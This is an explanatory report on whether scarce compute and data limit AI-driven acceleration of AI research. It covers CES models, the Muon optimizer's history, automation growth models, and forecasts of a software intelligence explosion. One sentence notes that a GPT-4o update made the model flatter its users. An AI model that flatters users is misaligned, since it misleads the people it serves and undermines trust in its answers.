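# Bottlenecks in AI research: whether more intelligence alone can speed AI progress

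## How people, compute and data combine in AI research

AI research aims to make AI systems more capable, or to reach the same capability at lower cost. People have done most of the thinking so far, but AI systems now contribute a growing share, and a better system can help design its successor. Economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask whether AI progress could speed itself up and become much faster than it is today. A common reply is that research requires computers to run experiments and data to train AI systems, as well as thinking. If either computers or data run short, having more clever researchers may not help much. Economists call the scarce input a bottleneck, or a weak link.

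In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish five inputs. The first is cognitive labour, which means having ideas, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The next three are types of compute (computing power). Research compute runs experiments. Training compute is used for a model's final training run, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference compute runs trained models, including AI systems doing research. The fifth input is data, the text, code and other material from which a model learns. Data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

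A laboratory has to divide its chips among the three uses, and the final training run can take only a small share. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite that estimate, found no public figures for what laboratories spend on inference for research. But they quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Inference compute is an unusual input because it supplies cognitive labour once AI systems can do research.

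### One idea, from proposal to training run

The history of an optimizer called Muon shows where AI research uses people, compute and data. An optimizer is the rule that converts each batch of training data into small changes to a model's weights. AdamW was the default optimizer for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Proposing Muon took mostly cognitive labour. Optimizers commonly keep a running average of recent changes, known as momentum. For a matrix of weights, this average can be strong in a few directions and weak in all the others. Muon orthogonalises the average, keeping its directions but making their strengths equal, so that learning is not confined to a few dominant directions. A few rounds of matrix multiplication approximate the result with little compute.

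The next step was small experiments, which required compute. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared the new rule with AdamW and two other optimizers on a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It claimed a gain of more than 30% in sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of data. The blogger varunneal traces Muon to the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Within about a year, the contest's record fell from 45 minutes to roughly 2.2 as competitors tested successive refinements of the optimizer. Such short runs need little compute, so at this stage having variants worth trying probably matters more than having more chips.

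Scaling tests take more compute. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested Muon on larger models, its advantage at first shrank as the models and the number of training tokens grew. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, traced this to some weights growing too large for the chips' number format to handle well. They added weight decay, a standard method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and checked it on a model of 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. They also corrected for the fact that the size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the matrix. They then compared Muon with AdamW on five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 9 to 39 billion tokens, after searching for AdamW's best settings to keep the comparison fair. Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training FLOPs (floating-point operations,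 the arithmetic steps that researchers count to measure compute).

Moonshot then trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on any one token. Its training run is hard to assign to a single input. It counts as training compute because the company released the model, but it was also an experiment. Liu and colleagues trained a twin with AdamW on 1.2 trillion tokens for comparison. After the same number of tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on a coding test and the twin scored 29.3. The two were level on a test of general knowledge, and the twin was ahead on one reasoning test.

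Moonshot found another fault when it tested plain Muon on a larger model, with 53 billion parameters, for its next flagship. The attention logits, the raw scores that determine how heavily one token weighs on another, rose above 1,000, and scores that large often disrupt training. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the fix, a rule that scales down the responsible weights whenever a score passes a threshold. With this fix, Moonshot trained a model of about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the training error. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 8,500 times as many as the largest of the five models in the scaling comparison.

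Every step used data, and good data was scarce for the full training run. Moonshot had a language model rewrite high-quality text in different styles, which used inference compute to produce more data. *Kimi K2* reports a trial on an early version of the model that compared this method with repeating the original text. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on a set of factual questions, and one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%.

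Other developers have since adopted Muon, including the makers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The size of the gain seems to depend on the setting. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a saving of 1.55 times for Muon, less than the roughly 1.9 times implied by Moonshot's 52%, and 2 times for a modified version. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matches or beats AdamW in runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, though the experimenters had to use AdamW for one type of layer.

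### Complements, substitutes and the CES formula

Moonshot used all five inputs, but we cannot tell from its record how far having more of one could have made up for having less of another. Suppose the company had had ten times as many researchers and the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two views of such a case. On one view, more thinking may replace some experiments, since researchers can design tests more carefully and run only the promising ones. On the other, someone eventually has to check the idea by experiment, which takes compute however good the thinking was.

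Two inputs are complements if more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, and substitutes if it can. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by a factor of about 1.4. If σ is 2, the laboratory quadruples its compute per researcher. Inputs count as complements when σ is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1. When labour becomes cheaper and σ is below 1, the laboratory spends a larger share of its budget on compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for four AI laboratories, and their estimates were above or below 1 depending on how they set up the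 model.

Economists usually put σ to work in a formula with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is cognitive labour and Y is what they produce together. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, takes Y to be the pace of progress in AI software. If we measure all three in multiples of today's levels, K = 1 and L = 1 give Y = 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Compute and labour are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive. The outer exponent 1/ρ undoes the inner one, so doubling both inputs doubles the output.

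If a = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at 1, then with ten times today's labour, L^ρ is 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace about 2.8 times today's.

| Cognitive labour, with compute fixed at 1 | ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
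| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 23.6 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceilings come from the negative exponent. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks the labour term towards zero, while the compute term stays the same. With ρ = −0.2, the bracket approaches 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32. In general the ceiling is a^(1/ρ) · K, so doubling compute doubles it. Forethought points out that, under this formula, adding AI researchers or making them smarter or faster thinkers could never push progress past the ceiling.

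At ρ = 0 the formula as written breaks down, because 1/ρ has no value, but it has a well-behaved limit. For ρ very close to zero, L^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln L, and likewise for K. The bracket becomes 1 + ρ[a ln K + (1 − a) ln L], and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives

Y = K^a · L^(1 − a)

which economists know as the Cobb–Douglas function. With a = 0.5 and K = 1 it is just the square root of L. Returns diminish, since a hundredfold increase in labour buys only a tenfold increase in pace, but the square root of L passes any number you care to name if L is large enough. When ρ is positive labour does better still: at ρ = 0.5, or σ = 2, a thousand times the labour gives about 266 times the pace.

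The three columns of the table nearly agree when labour increases tenfold, but they range from under 6 to 1,000 when it increases a millionfold. We can therefore learn little from modest changes in the mix of inputs about what happens when one input becomes vastly more plentiful than the other.

### From research effort to the pace of progress

The CES formula describes one moment, so a model of progress over time also has to include how past discoveries affect later ones. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Muon needs 52% of AdamW's compute, so it would multiply A by about 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total gain between 2019 and 2026 was a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year,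 based on a simple measure, the training time needed to match the older model GPT-2.

The research equation, leaving out a constant that only sets the units, is:

rate of change of A = R^λ · A^(1 − β)

R is research effort, which Whitfill and Wu calculate from research compute and cognitive labour using the CES formula. The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If ten teams are likely to find the same idea in the same month, λ is lower, and at λ = 0.5 doubling the pace takes four times the effort. The exponent β (beta) is idea difficulty, or how fast further improvements get harder to find as A rises. Some papers write φ for 1 − β.

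Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportional improvement per year:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

If research effort stays constant and β is positive, growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues note that this matches experience in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

When AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on A. Whitfill and Wu assume that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same inference compute can run twice as many AI researchers. If research effort rises in proportion to A, then R^λ is proportional to A^λ, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up when λ exceeds β, stays constant when the two are equal and slows when β is larger.

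If λ = 1 and β = 0.4 (convenient values, not estimates), each doubling of A takes about 66% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together take less than two more years, so in the model A becomes infinite within three years.

A fixed input can cap R. Once R reaches that cap, the growth rate of A falls as A^(−β), whatever the value of λ. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A takes 1.32 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about twelve times as long as the first. The cap ends the acceleration and then slows progress, but progress never stops.

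The slowdown can start well before R comes near its cap. Suppose AI systems do all the research, their number rises in proportion to A, compute stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2. At first, an extra 1% of labour adds 0.5% to research effort, which outweighs the 0.4% lost through β, so growth speeds up. But each extra 1% of labour adds less than the last. By the time A has risen 7.6-fold, the gain has fallen to 0.4% and growth peaks at only 11% above its starting rate. Research effort is then 2.5 times its initial level, far below the cap of 32 times. When A has risen a thousandfold, growth is at two thirds of its starting rate.

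The outcome is very sensitive to β. With β = 0.2 and everything else the same, growth keeps speeding up until A has risen about a thousandfold, and peaks at 2.6 times its starting rate. A laboratory could therefore make a lot of progress before the cap had much effect.

Whitfill and Wu work out when growth can keep accelerating while the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β. If σ equals 1, the condition is stricter, and (1 − a)λ has to exceed β, because labour's weight is only 1 − a. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce accelerating growth without AI.

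### Self-improvement, acceleration and explosion

Recursive self-improvement here means that AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers apply the term to any technology that helps to improve itself, which would include most tools in history, while a 2026 essay from Anthropic reserves it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. By this report's definition, it has already happened, though on a scale far short of a runaway process. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, which discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

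Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in people, compute or other outside inputs. In the research equation, this means that the growth rate of A rises with A while outside inputs stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition as a product of elasticities that laboratories could in principle measure. They also warn that it can hold for a while and then fail, producing a growth spurt. The example with ρ = −0.2 is such a spurt, and its length depends on β.

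A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips fixed. Revenue from AI products could also speed up progress by paying for more chips, but this does not count because it adds hardware. How much acceleration counts as an "explosion" is partly a matter of taste. Forethought proposes a threshold of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year, without new hardware. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in the mathematical sense, to mean that capabilities grow to infinity in finite time. Physical limits rule out infinite capabilities, but growth can follow the formula for a while before reaching those limits.

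The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. In the models above, it does not necessarily follow. Even when AI systems can supply all the cognitive labour in research, whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much parallel work overlaps, and whether compute and labour are complements. In the example with ρ = −0.2 and β = 0.4, AI systems do all the research from the first day, but growth peaks at only 11% above its initial rate.

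## The case that scarce inputs will hold AI progress back

Economists who expect scarce inputs to hold AI progress back usually think that σ is well below 1, in research as in the rest of the economy. Their reasoning comes from older work on why some countries are so much poorer than others.

### O-rings and weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart after launch in 1986. In his model, a product requires many tasks and a mistake in any of them can destroy much of its value, so expected output depends on all the tasks' success rates multiplied together. If workers get each of ten tasks right 99% of the time, the firm keeps about 90% of the full value. If one task's success rate drops to 50%, the firm keeps 46%, and perfecting the other nine tasks raises that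 only to 50%.

In 2011, Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of innovation underlies the research equation, extended the idea from single firms to whole economies. Factories need electricity, transport and raw materials. If these inputs are complements, an unreliable power supply is what Jones called a weak link, and it limits output however good the factories are.

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. They described automation as machines taking over a growing range of tasks from people, with σ below 1 between tasks. Suppose a product takes two tasks, each accounting for half its cost, and σ is 0.5. If machines make one task 100 times more productive, output does not quite double. The improved task's share of the cost falls from half to about 1%, and the other task accounts for the rest. Making the improved task another 100 times more productive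 would add only 1% to output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services that are hard to mechanise take up a growing share of spending.

Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. But this argument holds only if some such tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the 2017 paper allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

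### What automation has contributed so far

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to quantify the theory. In their model, output is a CES combination of a fixed range of tasks, with σ below 1, which makes the tasks complements. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no gain at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines keep improving while people get better at a given task only slowly.

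To measure this, Jones and Tonetti had to know which tasks firms had automated and when. No statistical agency publishes this data, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks of each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. On these estimates, machines in US private business took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The economists infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

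They then worked out what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines improved at their historical pace. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour cannot explain. When they froze automation in 1987 instead, the loss was 20% in the computer industry, 50% in software and 57% in motor vehicles. Even infinitely good machines would not have helped much if confined to the tasks already automated by 1950.

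Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026 attribute more than 50% of past growth to automation, while Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, says "around half". All these figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the machines' lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The broad claim that growth came from automating more tasks is plausible without those estimates, but the percentages are uncertain.

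### What a free task is worth

How much would output grow if one group of tasks cost nothing at all? Let s be the share of total cost that these tasks account for today. In the CES formula, output raised to the power ρ is a sum of terms, one for each group of tasks, and each group's share of that sum equals its share of cost. When σ is below 1, the term for the free tasks shrinks to zero, so the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Undoing the exponent gives

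gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, the outer exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to a broader set of cognitive tasks, which they assume account for half of all pay, or a third of GDP.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
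| Cognitive tasks (s = 1/3) | +14% | +50% | +238% |

Free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer if σ is 1/2. The calculation leaves out any effect on the discovery of new ideas, which Jones and Tonetti add later. The result is the CES ceiling expressed in cost shares.

The gain depends heavily on σ, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They start from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Gechert and colleagues survey such studies and favour about 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Firms in these studies could respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits for σ between tasks.

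Their other evidence comes from computing, which became vastly cheaper over half a century. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as prices fell. Computers' share of all income paid to capital and labour did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that our desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

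This is good evidence that abundant calculation did not make up for shortages of other inputs. It is weaker evidence about AI, because computers in those decades could do only a narrow part of thinking. A system that chooses which matrix to invert, as well as inverting it, removes one of the weak links in Jones's example.

### Simulated futures and their critics

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti make the production of ideas part of their model. Firms spend part of their output on research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The economists run this loop at two speeds. In the slow scenario, machines throughout the economy improve at the rate seen in private business since 1950. In the fast one, they improve as quickly as in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people widened by 9.5 percentage points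 a year.

In the slow scenario, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. An earlier version of the paper, from January, gave gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The results are almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them for good. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, but falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, if people keep their 3%.

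The number Φ measures the strength of the feedback loop, and growth can explode if Φ exceeds 1. In the slow scenario, Φ is 0.95. Growth eventually approaches 19% a year, provided that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero, but this takes far longer than a century. In the fast scenario, Φ is about 2. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides that Charles Jones presented in May 2026 include a revised fast scenario, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13%. A growth explosion is therefore possible under the model's assumptions, but it takes decades even with a strong feedback loop.

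The main objection is that these simulations assume slow automation from the start. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the model has nothing specific to AI. It has one general stock of ideas, which improves machines across all tasks, whereas companies have strong incentives to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model also can't represent AI research speeding up further AI research, because it doesn't separate AI ideas from other ideas. Coey also doubts that parameters fitted to the past 40 years or more will still apply once AI changes research. If AI helps scientists find and recombine earlier work, or choose better hypotheses, research may become more productive. He suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI, since slow growth in human labour is the main drag in the model. But he concedes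 that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to model.

The blog Bayesian Investor makes the objection more concrete. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, when, by his reading, Jones's fast scenario has it at 13%. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. The blogger thinks general-purpose robots are close, so he expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He thinks σ between tasks hardly matters once human labour is no longer the weak link.

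The critics are right that the fast scenario is less extreme than it sounds. In that scenario, machines start by taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, they would need about 17 years to take over half of the tasks, although the rate rises during the simulation. None of the simulations has AI taking over most cognitive work within five years.

But faster automation of human tasks answers only part of the argument. The Bayesian Investor blogger himself expects weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030. In AI research, compute is the input most likely to run short, and chips stay scarce however quickly AI systems take over the thinking.

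### The returns to intelligence in research

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that we should ask about "the marginal returns to intelligence". He meant how much being smarter helps with a task, and what else becomes limiting once intelligence is plentiful. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) gives a way to calculate these returns.

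In Jones's framework, a research project consists of many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and the project's pace is a CES combination of them. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to get the fastest progress. The effect of AI then depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Jones represents this last factor with a parameter that plays the role of ρ.

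If a laboratory's machines become slightly more productive, say by 1%, progress speeds up by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. Salaries take up about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so the machines' share is at most about a third. That share also shrinks as the machines get better, for the same reason that computers' share of income fell.

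For large improvements, Benjamin Jones mostly uses ρ = −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. With that value, if all machines in research became infinitely productive at the tasks they do now, progress would become 2.25 times as fast. If AI accounts for only half of those tasks, and microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings account for the rest, progress would become 1.44 times as fast.

With the same σ and the same cost share of a third, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 1.5 rather than 2.25. The higher figure comes from letting a laboratory that no longer has to pay for its machine tasks spend that money on its other tasks. Those tasks used to take two thirds of the budget, so the laboratory can now buy 1.5 times as much of them, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. This works if the laboratory can buy more of what is scarce at today's prices, but less well if every laboratory wants the same chips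 at the same time.

Much larger gains come when AI takes over tasks from people. If AI is infinitely good at everything it does, taking over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers do now makes progress 4 times as fast. Taking over half makes it 9 times as fast, and taking over 90% makes it 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, so with ρ = −1 it has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, no matter how intelligent it is. Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones concludes that even that country would not be transformative by his definition if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

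In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Benjamin Jones (2026) gave the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes new materials. GNoME suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. In Jones's view, such a proposal is often the start of the research, because someone then has to find out whether the material is useful.

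There is some evidence for his choice of ρ = −1. In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the parameter in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, found it negative in all of them, and put the median at about −1. But they relied on differences in the people on each project, so their estimates are only weak evidence about teams in which one kind of worker is almost free. Jones also points to economics, his own field. His computer takes a minute to run a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

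He accepts that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but he expects much smaller gains where experiments make up much of the work, as in drug development or particle physics. On this view, how much a superintelligence could speed up AI research depends heavily on which kind of field it is.

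### AI research as an experimental science

Those who expect bottlenecks see AI research as an experimental science. Researchers can rarely prove in advance that a change to their code will make a model better, so they have to train a model with the change and measure the result. For example, Moonshot AI found both faults in the Muon optimizer only by training larger models. A cleverer researcher might have foreseen them, but someone would still have needed chips to check.

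Suppose that AI makes all the thinking in AI research free and that σ is 0.5. If experiments account for half the cost of research today, the economists' formulas imply that progress doubles with a fixed stock of chips, or quadruples if laboratories can spend the money they save on more chips at the same price. If experiments account for only a tenth of the cost, progress increases 10-fold with a fixed stock of chips, or 100-fold if laboratories can buy more.

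Epoch AI has made the argument by analogy with factories. It took Oberfield and Raval's estimate of σ for US manufacturing, 0.7, and asked what would follow if chips and AI researchers combined in the same way as machines and factory workers. It concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would fizzle out before algorithms became ten times more efficient. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks, quotes Epoch's post to dispute it.

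The research equation gives a similar result if we rerun the earlier example of fully automated research with σ = 0.7. Unlimited labour can then speed up research at most about fivefold. With β = 0.4, growth peaks at 5% above its starting rate when efficiency has risen 2.6-fold, and is slower than at the start by the time efficiency has risen tenfold. But with β = 0.2, growth keeps speeding up until efficiency has risen 25-fold, and peaks at nearly 1.6 times its starting rate. Epoch's conclusion therefore depends on how fast ideas get harder to find as well as on σ.

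The analogy between manufacturing and AI research is loose. Oberfield and Raval observed factories whose mix of machines and workers varied within a fairly ordinary range, so we can infer little from them about a millionfold increase in one input. Chips and researchers may also combine quite differently from factory machines and workers. The manufacturing figure is best read as a reason to take low values of σ seriously, not as an estimate for AI research.

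The growing difficulty of finding new ideas strengthens the case, because it slows progress even when no input is scarce. Benjamin Jones expects a surge in AI capabilities to speed up progress more at first than later. He cites evidence from Bloom and colleagues (2020) on economic growth and on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If AI research is similar, the easy discoveries would eventually run out while chips were still scarce.

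### A practitioner's brakes

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the blog Interconnects, reaches a similar conclusion from experience. His 2025 post *State of play of AI progress* responds to AI 2027, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems make AI research first twice as fast and eventually 100 times as fast within a few years. Lambert thinks this is very unlikely. He argues that research could speed up that much only if nothing held it back except the difficulty of writing code and getting the most out of the chips.

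In Lambert's account, the work is much messier. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes launch a large training run on little more than a feeling. AI systems are good at using rapid trial and error to improve a narrow measure, such as a model's training error or a benchmark score. Lambert accepts that this makes models better, but he doubts that it produces the kind of idea that led someone to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, or to scale up the trial-and-reward training behind the reasoning model o1.

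He thinks progress in algorithms comes mainly from data, and that producing this data is hard to automate. While building Tülu 3, an open model, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, since nobody could have reached it by steadily optimising one score. Developers also have to judge which of two answers is better, and he thought language models were not much better at this than people. A company can easily get this wrong, as when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users.

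Lambert considers how laboratories allocate compute, which the formulas leave out. Chips are already short at every leading laboratory, and he expects managers to put most of them toward fairly safe improvements to the next model. He thinks it unlikely that managers would let AI systems spend billions of dollars' worth of compute on their own ideas. He also notes that recent progress has gone along with growing compute, so he doubts that better software alone could sustain it.

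Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the more we understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert sees a version of this in AI products. GPT-4 was a single set of weights, whereas ChatGPT now also relies on search, code execution and memory, and he expects each change to matter less as more components are added.

None of this is a measurement, and some of it is about what AI systems could do in 2025. A system with better research judgement would weaken the point about intuition, and managers might give it more chips if its experiments succeeded. Lambert takes a falling share of compute for research as evidence for his view, because companies would put research ahead of serving customers if a little more compute for research produced much faster progress. He cites Meta, which used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train Llama 3. That comparison leaves out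 the experiments before the final run, which can take far more compute than the run itself. The share is also harder to interpret now that companies use AI systems to do research, because some of the compute used to run models is also research compute.

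## The case that AI researchers can work around scarce compute

AI software seems to have improved faster than the number of people working on it has grown. If AI systems did the research, each improvement might therefore add more research effort than the next improvement required, and progress would speed up. Eth and Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

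### What a doubling of effort buys

Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and in the model infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last and slows down if it takes more.

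Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. If compute doesn't matter, r is λ/β in the research equation, so r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

We can estimate r today by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the number of human researchers grows. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch AI.

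| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields, although its range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is their own rough calculation. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

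Eth and Davidson think these figures are too low for AI as a whole. The figures leave out most improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better prompts and tools, and they measure efficiency but not new abilities. Correcting for each omission might double the estimate of r, so their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

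If compute never ran short, an r in that range would imply that progress speeds up. But researchers had more compute every year while they made these improvements, and the added compute may explain some of the gains. Larger machines also let researchers make easy discoveries that were impossible at a smaller scale. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed. This adjustment is a judgement, and the new range allows for both acceleration and slowdown. They still call an explosion "at least decently likely".

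Eth and Davidson are more confident that there would be plenty of AI systems to do the research. The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first copies may be slow. If each one needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million would do the work of only a few thousand experts, though better software would soon make them more efficient.

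Training time could also slow progress, since a leading model takes months to train. A laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training run. For instance, if algorithms became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could train a new model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

### Davidson's replies to the economists

In April 2025 Davidson examined compute bottlenecks more closely in a research note for Forethought. He starts from the sceptics' formula. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15. If compute and labour have equal weight, these values put the maximum pace of research at between about 2 and 100 times today's. Davidson gives several reasons why the maximum may be higher in AI research, roughly in ascending order of importance.

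Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but AI labour could grow by several orders of magnitude. If labour doubles and compute stays fixed, research speeds up by 38% when ρ is −0.4 and by 41% when ρ is 0. These results are so close that such cases can hardly show which value would hold for a millionfold increase. As Davidson says, nobody has tested the formula over so wide a range. But this makes optimistic forecasts less certain too, and it is no reason to think the true limit is higher rather than lower.

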